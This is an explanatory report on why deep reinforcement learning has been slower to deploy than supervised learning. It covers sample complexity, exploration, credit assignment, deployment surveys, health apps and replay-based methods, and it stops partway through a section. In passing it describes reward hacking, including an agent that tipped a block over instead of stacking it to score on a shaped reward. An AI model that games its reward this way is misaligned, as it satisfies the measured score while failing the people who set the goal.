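# Why deep reinforcement learning has been harder to deploy than supervised learning

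## How reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions through trial, error and reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with many layers to make those decisions. During the 2010s it produced programs that played some board games and video games better than any person, and controllers that made simulated robots walk. Supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the correct answer, moved into everyday products much faster. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), working in Google's research groups, reported in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning methods worked on many simulated tasks but were much slower to be adopted for real problems.

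Reinforcement learning is harder to deploy than supervised learning largely for three reasons, all of which follow from how the learning problem is set up. It needs a great deal of interaction with the system it controls, has trouble connecting a late reward with the actions that led to it, and often has to act without observing everything that matters.

### Labelled examples and the interaction loop

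In supervised learning, an engineer starts with a fixed set of examples, each paired with its correct answer, such as photographs labeled with the object they show or emails marked as spam or not spam. The network produces an answer for each example. A loss function measures how far that answer is from the correct one, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Engineers usually keep some examples out of training, and accuracy on these is a fair estimate of accuracy in use, as long as future cases resemble the examples.

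Reinforcement learning has no set of labeled examples. A learner, the *agent*, acts on a system, the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation, outputs an action, and then receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. The environment changes, partly because of the action, and the cycle repeats. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

For a controller that heats an office building, the observation is the temperature in each room and outdoors, the action is a setting for the heating valves, and the reward is a number that falls further below zero as fuel use and staff discomfort increase. An episode might last a day. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, here a neural network. Training aims for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole episode, which can mean accepting a poor reward now. For example, burning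 gas in an empty building at five in the morning lowers the reward at that time, but the controller makes up for it at nine, when the staff arrive to warm rooms.

### Return, value and the policy gradient

The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines it as

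$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $T$ is the step at which the episode ends. The sum runs over every step from $t$ to the last, $T-1$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. If the remaining rewards are 2, 3 and 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return is 2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 = 7.94. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so succeeding sooner gives a slightly higher return. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

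The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively plans. The *horizon* of a task is the number of decisions over which an action's consequences matter, and a discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At $\gamma = 0.95$ that is 20 steps, which is two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, or five hours for a heating controller that acts every fifteen minutes.

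Nobody knows the return until the episode is over. A *value function* is a learned prediction of it. $V(s)$ is the average return that follows state $s$ if the agent keeps to its current policy, where a state is a description of the environment that contains everything relevant to what happens next. A second version, $Q(s,a)$, predicts the return after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. One way to train such a prediction is to wait until the episode ends and use the return that actually occurred, the *Monte Carlo return*. The alternative, *bootstrapping* or temporal-difference learning, updates the prediction after a single step:

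$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The agent has just left state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, and $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the correction. $r + \gamma V(s')$ is a new estimate of the return, made from one real reward and the network's own prediction for the next state. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate and the old one. Suppose the old prediction is 5, the reward is 1, the prediction for the next state is 6, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The new estimate is 6.4, the gap is 1.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction from 5 to 5.14. The method can learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end, but its training target depends partly on the network's own prediction, which may be wrong.

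A value function alone does not choose actions. Some methods learn $Q$ and pick the action with the highest predicted return. Others change the policy directly, and the basic *policy-gradient* update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the policy network, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action $a_t$ that the agent took in state $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest. The sum runs over every step of the episode, and the factor $\gamma^t$ gives later steps less weight. After an episode, the update makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, or less likely if that return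 was negative. The update requires no knowledge of how the environment works, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Where the two kinds of learning part

An ordinary classifier learns by almost the same formula. For an example $x$ with correct label $y$, its usual update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability of the correct label. The policy-gradient update replaces that label with the action the agent took and weights the gradient by the return. A reward only scores the action taken, without identifying the best one as a label does. If the heating controller opens the valves halfway and receives −3, it cannot tell from that score whether opening them fully would have earned −1 or −10. It has to try that to find out, probably several times, since the weather and the number of people in the building also affect the score.

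The agent's behaviour also determines what data it gets. A classifier's training photographs stay the same however badly it performs, but a heating controller that never warms the building early collects no data on warm mornings, so it can't learn that they are better. It therefore has to *explore* by taking some actions that currently look inferior, which can leave occupants cold in a real building. The data also shift as the policy improves, because a better policy leads to different situations. *On-policy* methods learn only from data gathered by the current policy and discard the rest, while *off-policy* methods can also use data from other policies. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past behaviour, with no new interaction. Supervised learning also uses a fixed dataset, but the offline log contains results only for the actions that the earlier controller took.

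In supervised learning, each label belongs to a specific example. In reinforcement learning, the result of an action may appear many steps later, mixed with the results of everything the agent did in between. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called *credit assignment*. As an example of a long delay, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, describe a medical treatment whose effects may appear hours or months later.

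An agent's current observation may also leave out something that matters for its next decision, a condition called *partial observability*. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where the same view of a door can occur in many places and each place may call for a different move. The heating controller has the same problem when someone leaves a window open. Classifiers also work with incomplete information, but a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, whereas an agent's mistake changes its next situation and sometimes the rest of the episode.

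### What the lag consists of

*Deployment* here means that a learned policy routinely makes decisions in a real system, so laboratory demonstrations and single field trials do not count. The *lag* means that deep reinforcement learning, despite its achievements in games and simulators, rarely reaches this kind of use compared with supervised learning.

No census of deployments exists, so nobody can quantify the lag. For examples, Murphy refers readers to a few informal lists kept by individual researchers and groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a chapter on field deployments, sorted by domain, from online recommendations to physical systems. Published work also misses some commercial use because companies do not always disclose their methods. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of expert ratings of maturity and reviews that compare prototypes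 with working systems.

The most careful grading covers robots. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sorted published work into six levels:

- Level 0: tests in simulation only
- Level 1: tests in limited laboratory conditions
- Level 2: tests in varied laboratory conditions
- Level 3: tests in confined real-world operating conditions
- Level 4: tests in varied and representative real-world conditions
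- Level 5: use in commercial products

In robotics, the most mature reported results for deep reinforcement learning were in four-legged walking, where ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have all reported using it in their robots' controllers. Two-legged walking was less advanced. Commercial navigation systems still relied mainly on classical planning, and methods for grasping and handling objects had few deployments outside the laboratory. Work on city driving had stayed in simulation or tightly confined field tests, though one team ran a learned cruise-control policy on 100 cars within manually set safety thresholds. Robots that work physically with people had seen the least success. Many warehouse robots use machine learning to detect objects and choose grasps, but control the arm with conventional methods.

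Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their grading has limits. They could judge only from what each paper reported, many papers described a single real-world trial, and a level measures how mature a solution is for its own task, however easy the task. They also set out to review successes, so the survey cannot show what share of attempts fail. Still, these problems seem too small to explain the pattern across skills. The vast majority of the successes involved short horizons, and the more mature ones mostly came from training in a simulator.

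Deployments are also scarce outside robotics. Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, concluded that proofs of concept substantially outnumbered reported deployments, and that most studies left real-world testing as future work. They did find working systems, including Google's Loon, which used a learned controller to keep stratospheric balloons in position, and a Facebook platform that decided when to send notifications. They attributed the shortage to prototypes usually handling only some of the situations an operator must deal with, which makes operators hesitate to install a prototype until it can handle the rest.

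Two papers suggest that the shortage persists in some fields. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning studies for connected devices, in areas such as building automation, traffic and railways, have not gone beyond simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that very few studies of such energy systems address real deployment. None of these reviews counts supervised systems, so the claim that supervised learning spread faster is based on general experience.

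### Nine obstacles, and three that matter most here

The most influential account of what stands in the way is a list of nine challenges, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues published in 2019 and expanded in 2020 with examples from robotics, healthcare and recommender systems (the software that picks videos or products for a user):

1. Learning on the real system from few samples. Robot time is expensive, and patient records may be scarce.
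2. Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards. Some users respond to a recommendation long after they receive it.
3. Large numbers of possible observations and actions. A recommender may choose among millions of items.
4. Constraints that the policy should rarely or never break, such as a limit on joint speed or a patient's allergy.
5. Hidden or changing conditions, such as wear in a motor or the mood of a user.
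6. Rewards that combine several goals or specify them poorly. A robot's owner wants speed, but also low energy use and little wear.
7. Fast responses. A recommender has milliseconds to answer.
8. Learning offline from the logs of an earlier controller.
9. Policies whose reasons an operator can understand, as a doctor would need before following a treatment plan.

The list reflects expert judgement rather than a tally of failed projects. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that many real systems present all nine challenges to some degree, and they built simulated tasks to measure how each one, except the need for explanations, affects learning. Several of the nine fall under the three causes that the rest of this report covers most. Limited samples and learning from logs concern the supply of experience, late rewards make credit assignment harder, and hidden conditions make the environment partially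 observable.

On a real machine, an exploratory action can break equipment or injure someone, so the agent has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. Rewards are hard to write down because a designer must combine several aims into one number, and an agent that maximises a badly chosen number may do something nobody wanted, a failure known as reward hacking. Evaluation is also harder than in supervised learning. The average return can be high even when results for the worst-served user are terrible, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that estimating a new policy's performance from old logs becomes less reliable the more the new policy differs from the one that produced the logs.

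The gap has narrowed since 2024, mainly because developers now use reinforcement learning as a regular stage in training language models. Rawat counts this as a real-world use of the method, alongside recommendation, pricing and inventory control.

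## Why learning from reward needs so much experience

A heating controller that opens the valves halfway and receives a reward of −3 has learned very little. The small amount of information in each reward, which can be measured using information theory, is one reason learning from reward needs so much experience. The other reasons are that an agent must find rewarding behaviour before it can learn from it, and that its data become less useful as its policy changes.

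### How little a reward reveals

Suppose a network has to sort photographs into 1,000 equally common classes and knows nothing yet. A label singles out one class among 1,000, which amounts to $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Now replace the label with a reward. The network names a class and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An untrained network is right with probability $p = 0.001$, so the reward is almost always 0, which the network could have predicted. The average information in the reward is

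$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\approx 0.0100+0.0014\approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

It takes nearly 900 rewarded guesses to gain as much information as one label provides.

The gap narrows as the network improves. When it is right half the time, a reward carries 1 bit. A label carries about 6, if the remaining doubt is spread evenly over the other 999 classes. At 90% accuracy the figures are about 0.5 and 1.5 bits. Learning from reward is therefore least efficient at the start, and a network that already does the task moderately well gets far more out of each attempt. (Researchers have used similar arithmetic to estimate how much language models learn from reward per unit of compute.)

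These figures are upper limits, and real algorithms extract less information. A graded reward such as −3 can carry more information than a right-or-wrong signal, but part of it reflects things outside the agent's control, such as the weather.

### Exploration as a combination lock

So far every guess has received an immediate score, but in many tasks the agent has to make a series of correct choices before it receives any reward. For example, a lock might offer two actions at each of 20 steps and give a reward of 1 for exactly one sequence of 20 actions. There are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 sequences, so an agent that acts at random needs about a million episodes, on average, to open the lock once. An episode with 19 correct choices and one mistake gets 0, the same as one with 20 mistakes, so the agent gets no sign that it is close. With the basic policy-gradient update, an episode whose return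 is 0 doesn't change the network, so after half a million straight failures the agent still has the policy it started with.

Never repeating a failed sequence only halves the average number of episodes an agent needs, to about 524,000. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. For any algorithm, there is a lock with $A$ actions per step and $T$ steps on which it needs about $A^T/2$ episodes for an even chance of finding the best policy. Each additional step doubles the number of episodes needed for a two-action lock, and a two-action lock with 30 steps has more than a billion sequences.

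Rewards along the way make the problem much easier. If every correct action on the right path earns 1, each episode reveals at least one more step of the combination, so about 20 episodes are enough. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards, which is called *reward shaping*, but this can lead to reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), an essay by a robotics researcher, describes an agent that had to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block.

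An agent can also settle too early on behaviour that earns only a little reward. Irpan shows a simulated two-legged runner that learned to travel on its back. He guesses that random exploration led the agent to fall forward rather than stand still, and that it then found a flip that earned slightly more reward. From that point, he thinks, wriggling forward on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. He knew of no exploration technique that worked consistently across environments.

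### Data that go stale

A photograph labeled "dog" can be reused throughout training because its label stays correct whatever the network currently predicts. In reinforcement learning, the return from an episode depends on the policy that produced it. If a heating controller opens the valves at five and then wastes the heat by opening the vents at eight, the poor return is little evidence about how well opening the valves at five would work under a policy that no longer opens the vents. On-policy methods therefore discard old episodes and collect new ones.

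An alternative is to weight each old episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new one chooses one of them with probability 0.6. Each step then multiplies an episode's weight by 1.2 if it took the preferred action and by 0.8 if it took the other. Over 20 steps, this small change in policy gives an episode made up entirely of preferred actions a weight of $1.2^{20} \approx 38$, and one made up entirely of the other action a weight of $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$. A few episodes dominate the average, which makes the estimate unreliable.

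The mismatch between old data and a new policy has a standard measure, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on how much data these methods need, call the single-policy concentrability coefficient:

$$C^\star=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\star(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\star(s,a)$ is how often the best policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $d^b(s,a)$ is how often that pair appears in the data. When $C^\star$ is 1, the data match the best policy's behaviour. In the simplest case, a single decision with several options, the number of samples needed is proportional to $C^\star$. If the best choice is to open the valves early and the old controller did that on one day in 100, $C^\star$ is 100, and the log has to be about 100 times as long as one from a controller that always opened them early. If the old controller never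 opened them early, no amount of logging is enough.

Data on rarely tried actions can also mislead a learner. Chen and colleagues give the example of two options whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, with random noise of typical size 1 added to each observation. The log contains one trial of the bad option, and the rest are of the good one. A learner that picks the option with the higher recorded average loses at least 0.075 per decision on average, however long the log is, because the single trial of the bad option sometimes goes well by chance. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the estimate of any option with few trials.

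### What the theory predicts for a table of states

To see how the cost grows with the size of the task, theorists start with a case simple enough to solve: a finite table of $S$ states and $A$ actions, with a separate entry for each pair. They also often assume a simulator that can start from any state and try any action, which removes the exploration problem. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analysed an algorithm that samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and then plans as if those estimates were exact. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples it needs grows as

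$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in the predicted return of any action under the best policy. The formula omits a constant and a logarithmic factor. Azar and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can improve on this growth rate.

The cube comes from how errors add up over the horizon, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Returns can be as large as $H$, so with $n$ samples per state-action pair the error at a single step could be about $H/\sqrt{n}$, and the total over $H$ steps could reach $H^2/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping that total below $\varepsilon$ would take $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair, which was the best guarantee before 2012. Azar and colleagues showed that the randomness can't be at its worst at every step, because the variances of the separate steps have to add up to the variance of the whole return. The total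 error is then only about $H^{1.5}/\sqrt{n}$, so about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair are enough.

The lower bound relies on states that the agent tends to stay in, where a small error in an estimated probability causes a large error in the predicted return. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the agent stays there with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise gets no further reward, the expected return is about 50. If the probability is 0.98, the expected return is about 34, so an error of one percentage point changes the prediction by a third.

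A small task with 100 states and 10 actions has 1,000 state-action pairs. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives 1,000 × 8,000 = 8 million samples. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the horizon is five times as long and the formula gives 1 billion samples, 125 times as many.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the largest possible return also rises, from 20 to 100, so an error of 1 is 5% of the maximum in one case and 1% in the other. If the error is instead a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the maximum, then $\varepsilon = \kappa/(1-\gamma)$, and

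$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}=\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\,\kappa^2}$$

When the allowed error is set at 5% of the maximum possible return, two of the three powers of the horizon cancel, so the number of samples grows only in proportion to the horizon. The task then needs 8 million samples at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 40 million at $\gamma = 0.99$. With a horizon of one step, which is close to ordinary supervised estimation, it needs 400,000.

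Azar and colleagues proved their upper bound only for errors below 1, which is less than 1% of the maximum when $\gamma = 0.99$, so it doesn't cover the 5% case. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) reports that a 2020 analysis extended the range to errors up to $\sqrt{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is 10 here. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also addressed this gap, and Chen and colleagues give a proof that covers every error level, for both the learned policy and the predicted returns.

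These formulas show how the number of samples grows, but they predict the actual number poorly. With Azar and colleagues' constants, guaranteeing the result with 95% probability in the 8-million-sample case takes about 6.7 billion samples. The bigger limitation is that a table treats every state separately. Some Atari games have about 10 million reachable states in their opening moments. With three actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 5% error, the formula gives 1.2 trillion samples, or more than 600 years of play. Any practical method therefore has to generalise, by using what it learns in one state to act in similar ones.

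### Why good features may not be enough

Neural networks generalise by turning each situation into a list of numbers, called *features*, and combining them. Supervised learning needs relatively few examples when the features are good. If a weighted sum of $d$ features separates the classes, the number of labelled examples needed grows only as a modest power of $d$. Du, Kakade and colleagues proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) that good features do not guarantee this in reinforcement learning.

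Their proof uses the combination lock, drawn as a tree in which every choice leads to a new state and one final state pays. They give each state its own random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions as its features. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so if the weights are set equal to the paying state's own direction, the weighted sum comes out near 1 for that state and near 0 for all the others. A good linear predictor of the return therefore exists wherever the reward is. The features themselves, however, give no hint of where it is, and the agent still has to check the final states one by one. If the prediction error is $\delta$ and the episode has $H$ steps, the number of episodes needed is at least on the order of

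$$\min\{S,\;2^H,\;e^{d\delta^2/16}\}$$

With 20 steps, 10,000 features and returns between 0 and 1, the last term reaches $2^{20}$ at an error of about 0.15. The result holds even if the agent knows exactly where every action leads and only has to learn the reward.

The contrast with supervised learning is clearest for policies. Suppose the lock has a single feature, equal to +1 for one action and −1 for the other. The best action at each step then depends only on the sign of one weight, so the best policy consists of 20 signs. A teacher who opens the lock once provides 20 labels, which determine all 20 signs. An agent that learns from reward has to search about a million combinations of signs. Du and colleagues prove that learning from reward still takes exponentially many attempts even when the best action beats the alternatives by a clear margin, a condition that makes classification easier.

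This result doesn't apply to supervised learning, where the training examples come from the same kinds of cases the network will face in use. In reinforcement learning, the agent needs data from the situations a good policy would reach, but it can't collect that data until it has a good policy. Du and colleagues note that when the task has only one step, it becomes ordinary classification and no longer requires an exponential amount of experience.

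This left open whether exactly correct features would help. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that in general they don't. Even if a weighted sum of $d$ features perfectly predicts the best achievable return of every action, and a simulator lets the agent try any action in any state, the number of trials needed in the worst case is still exponential in $d$ or in the horizon, whichever is smaller. In their construction, the best action at the last step beats the others by a margin so small that the randomness in the rewards hides it. The margin grows only toward the start of the episode.

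Both results concern the worst case, and extra assumptions can remove the difficulty. Earlier work had shown that the agent chooses badly in at most $d$ episodes when nothing in the environment is random and the features are exactly right. Efficient algorithms also exist when the features accurately predict the returns of every policy, not just the best one. A designer usually can't check beforehand whether a real task meets any of these conditions.

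### Why practice is often easier than the worst case

One reply to the pessimistic theory is that long horizons add less difficulty than people once thought. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that, for a table of states with the total reward per episode limited to 1, the number of episodes needed has to grow in proportion to the horizon. A 2020 paper refuted this with an algorithm that was far too slow to run. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found an efficient one, which needs about

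$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The horizon appears only inside a logarithm. For small $\varepsilon$ this matches the cost of one-step decision problems, known as *contextual bandits*. It also explains the single power of the horizon that remained in the earlier formula: the number of episodes hardly changes, but each episode has more steps.

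Long tasks still need a lot of experience under this result, because an operator has to run all thousand steps of a thousand-step episode. The result also applies only to tabular problems, and its formula grows with $S$, so it doesn't help with the 20-step lock, which has about a million states when drawn as a tree. Long horizons cause a separate problem for neural networks, because errors in learned value predictions can build up from step to step.

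Laidlaw and colleagues asked why standard algorithms succeed at all, given that they explore more or less at random. They built complete tables for 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. All were deterministic, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps, and some had tens of millions of states. They ran two popular algorithms on each environment for 5 million steps. PPO, a policy-gradient method, found the best possible policy in 95 environments, and DQN, which learns $Q$, did so in 117.

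The researchers found that in about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by estimating how well each action turns out if every later action is random, then taking the best one. This simple rule was optimal in 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved, but in only 24 of the 60 that PPO didn't. Where the rule works, a good action tends to look good even when all the actions after it are random.

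Their measure of difficulty, the *effective horizon*, builds on this rule. An algorithm tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, finishes each with $m$ random playouts, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. This takes $T^2A^k m$ steps in total, or $T^2A^{H}$ with $H = k+\log_A m$. For the combination lock, $H$ is about as long as the episode, so the algorithm is no faster than trying every full sequence of actions. If every correct action earns a reward, $H$ stays small however long the episode lasts, even if all those rewards arrive together at the end.

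For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions per step, the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps of experience. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN each solved this task in fewer than 1.5 million, so the new bound is still more than a hundred times too high, but it ranks tasks well. Across the environments that PPO solved, the new bound's rank correlation with the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound.

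Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't cover randomness in the environment, continuous actions or a network's ability to generalise, and that computing it requires a complete table of the task. Their environments are also benchmarks, mostly games designed to be learnable. Even when a real task has a short effective horizon, an agent can try random actions only if the consequences are tolerable, as they are for valve settings in an office but not for drug doses.

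### From samples to physical time

The best-known example of how much experience deep reinforcement learning needs is DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, which used DQN and trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. According to Irpan, its median score across 57 games was still below the human level after this training. Two successors from 2017 reached that level, one after 70 million frames (about two weeks of play) and the other after 18 million (about 83 hours). Irpan remarks that most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes. However, they already have a lifetime of experience with objects and games, which the agent lacked.

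Irpan estimates that a simulated robot needs 100,000 to 10 million steps to learn to walk or reach, depending on the task. The table converts these numbers into time on a single real system running day and night.

| System | Time between decisions | 100,000 steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game at normal speed | 1/60 second | 28 minutes | 46 hours |
| Robot | 0.1 second | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
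| Building heating | 15 minutes | 2.9 years | 285 years |
| Health app, one user | 12 hours | 137 years | 13,700 years |

The robot figures leave out repairs, the time spent resetting the scene after each attempt, and the supervision needed to keep the machine from damaging itself. A simulator can run faster than real time and in thousands of copies at once, but operators of real systems often have only one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that using many copies shortens the wait without reducing the amount of data needed. Some groups have used several real robots at once, including the Google researchers whose robots made 580,000 grasp attempts.

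Real systems also yield less informative data. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that an agent that must avoid serious mistakes stays close to familiar behaviour, so its data cover only a small part of what could happen. On the lock, such an agent would keep trying the same few combinations.

### Learning with patients and other people

Interaction is scarcest when an agent has to learn from people. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the statistical problems in health apps, tutoring programs, recommender systems and robots that work with people. They observe that successes of deep reinforcement learning tend to share two conditions: the agent can practise extensively, on the real system or in an accurate simulator, and the task hardly changes afterwards. Health apps usually meet neither condition. The survey's example of a success is the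 agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, and its developers then used the finished policy without further learning.

An app that prompts its users to take a walk can learn from only a few decisions per person per day, and every exploratory prompt risks annoying someone. Users who receive too many ignore them or delete the app, and deleting it ends the data collection. Even finding out whether prompts increase activity takes a long time. Suppose a prompt raises a person's activity by a fifth of its standard deviation across occasions. An 80% chance of detecting that effect in a standard trial requires about 390 observations with the prompt and 390 without it. At two decisions a day, collecting them from one person takes more than a year.

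Developers can *pool* data, so that the app uses what it learns from one user to make decisions for all the others. Pooling speeds up learning, but it shifts every user's treatment toward what suits the average person, so some systems combine shared estimates with individual ones. Pooling also complicates later analysis, because each user's treatment depends on how other users responded, and ordinary statistical tests assume that participants are independent. Gazi and colleagues cite work showing that if the model of the reward is too simple, a pooled policy for one person may never converge, even as the number of users grows without limit.

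Another way to save data is to plan less far ahead. A smaller discount factor makes returns less variable and easier to estimate, but it ignores slow effects such as users losing interest. Gazi and colleagues describe adaptive experiments, in which an algorithm gradually assigns more participants to the treatments that are working, as a mature use of reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments make a single decision per participant. This is the extreme case, a horizon of one, where the theory predicts that learning needs the least data.

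HeartSteps, a phone-based program that encourages physical activity, combines these compromises. Its first deployment, with inactive adults in the American Midwest, used no learning algorithm. At each decision point the program chose at random, with 60–40 odds, whether to send an activity suggestion. The second deployment, with adults who had mildly raised blood pressure, used an algorithm that learned separately for each person. One person's data were too few to learn long-term effects, so the researchers estimated those effects once, from the first study, and added them to the immediate reward, which came from the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. They accepted some bias, since the new participants differed from the earlier ones, so that the algorithm could learn within the study. They also kept the probability of each action away from 0 and 1, which probably reduced the short-term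 benefit but made the data more useful for designing the next version.

The third deployment also involved adults with raised blood pressure, and the fourth involved adults with obesity in the Southwest. Between versions, the team removed suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and changed the outcome that the program tries to improve. Each of these changes makes some of the earlier data less relevant, as do changes in the policy. The team also can't correct the learning algorithm partway through a trial, because clinical trials often require researchers to specify it in advance and changing it would invalidate the results.

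## Methods that learn from fewer interactions

Researchers have found two main ways to reduce the experience that deep reinforcement learning needs. Some methods store every interaction and train on it many times. Others learn a model of the environment and train the agent inside it. Most of the best methods of both kinds also train the network to predict what the agent will observe next. This provides a training signal at every step, with far more information than a reward.

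### The Atari 100k test

Most of the evidence comes from Atari 100k, a 2019 benchmark. An agent starts untrained in each of 26 Atari games and gets 100,000 decisions per game. The game repeats each chosen action for four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. The professional tester who set the human reference scores had about as long to practise, according to Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) in *Bigger, Better, Faster*.

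Because games use different point scales, researchers convert each result to a *human-normalised score*:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the tester. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points scores 0.5. Papers report the mean and median over the 26 games, and often the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of all runs.

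The test is easier than many real tasks. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that it leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory. The games also contain no randomness.

### Using each interaction many times

An off-policy agent can keep its experience in a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that each record a state, an action, a reward and the next state. During training it draws random batches from the buffer and moves its prediction $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

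$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The target assumes that the agent's next action is the one with the highest estimated value, regardless of what the old policy did, so old steps remain usable. The *replay ratio* is the number of network updates per interaction. DQN had a replay ratio of 0.25 and trained on batches of 32 steps, so it used each step about 8 times. With the same batch size, a replay ratio of 8 would use each step about 256 times.

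Simply raising the ratio eventually makes agents worse. One reason is that the target takes a maximum over estimated values, which tends to select overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum is 0.5 too high on average. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states.

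*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a related problem. When an action earns a reward, training raises its estimated value in that state and in similar states, including the next one. The same action then tends to have the highest estimated value in the next state, and because the training target includes that value, the estimate rises further. If the agent keeps replaying one such step, the estimate climbs toward $r/(1-\gamma)$. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 100, even if the agent can earn the reward only once.

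Heavy data reuse also damages the network, which tends to overfit its earliest experience and then adapt poorly to later data, a problem known as loss of *plasticity*. A value network needs to keep adapting because its targets change whenever its own predictions or the policy change. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that a few parameters in some layers grew very large while most barely changed, and that this imbalance worsened as the replay ratio rose.

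### BBF, a worked example

BBF, an agent that Schwarzer and colleagues built in 2023, combines several fixes. It learns $Q$ without a world model and has a replay ratio of 8, which is 32 times DQN's.

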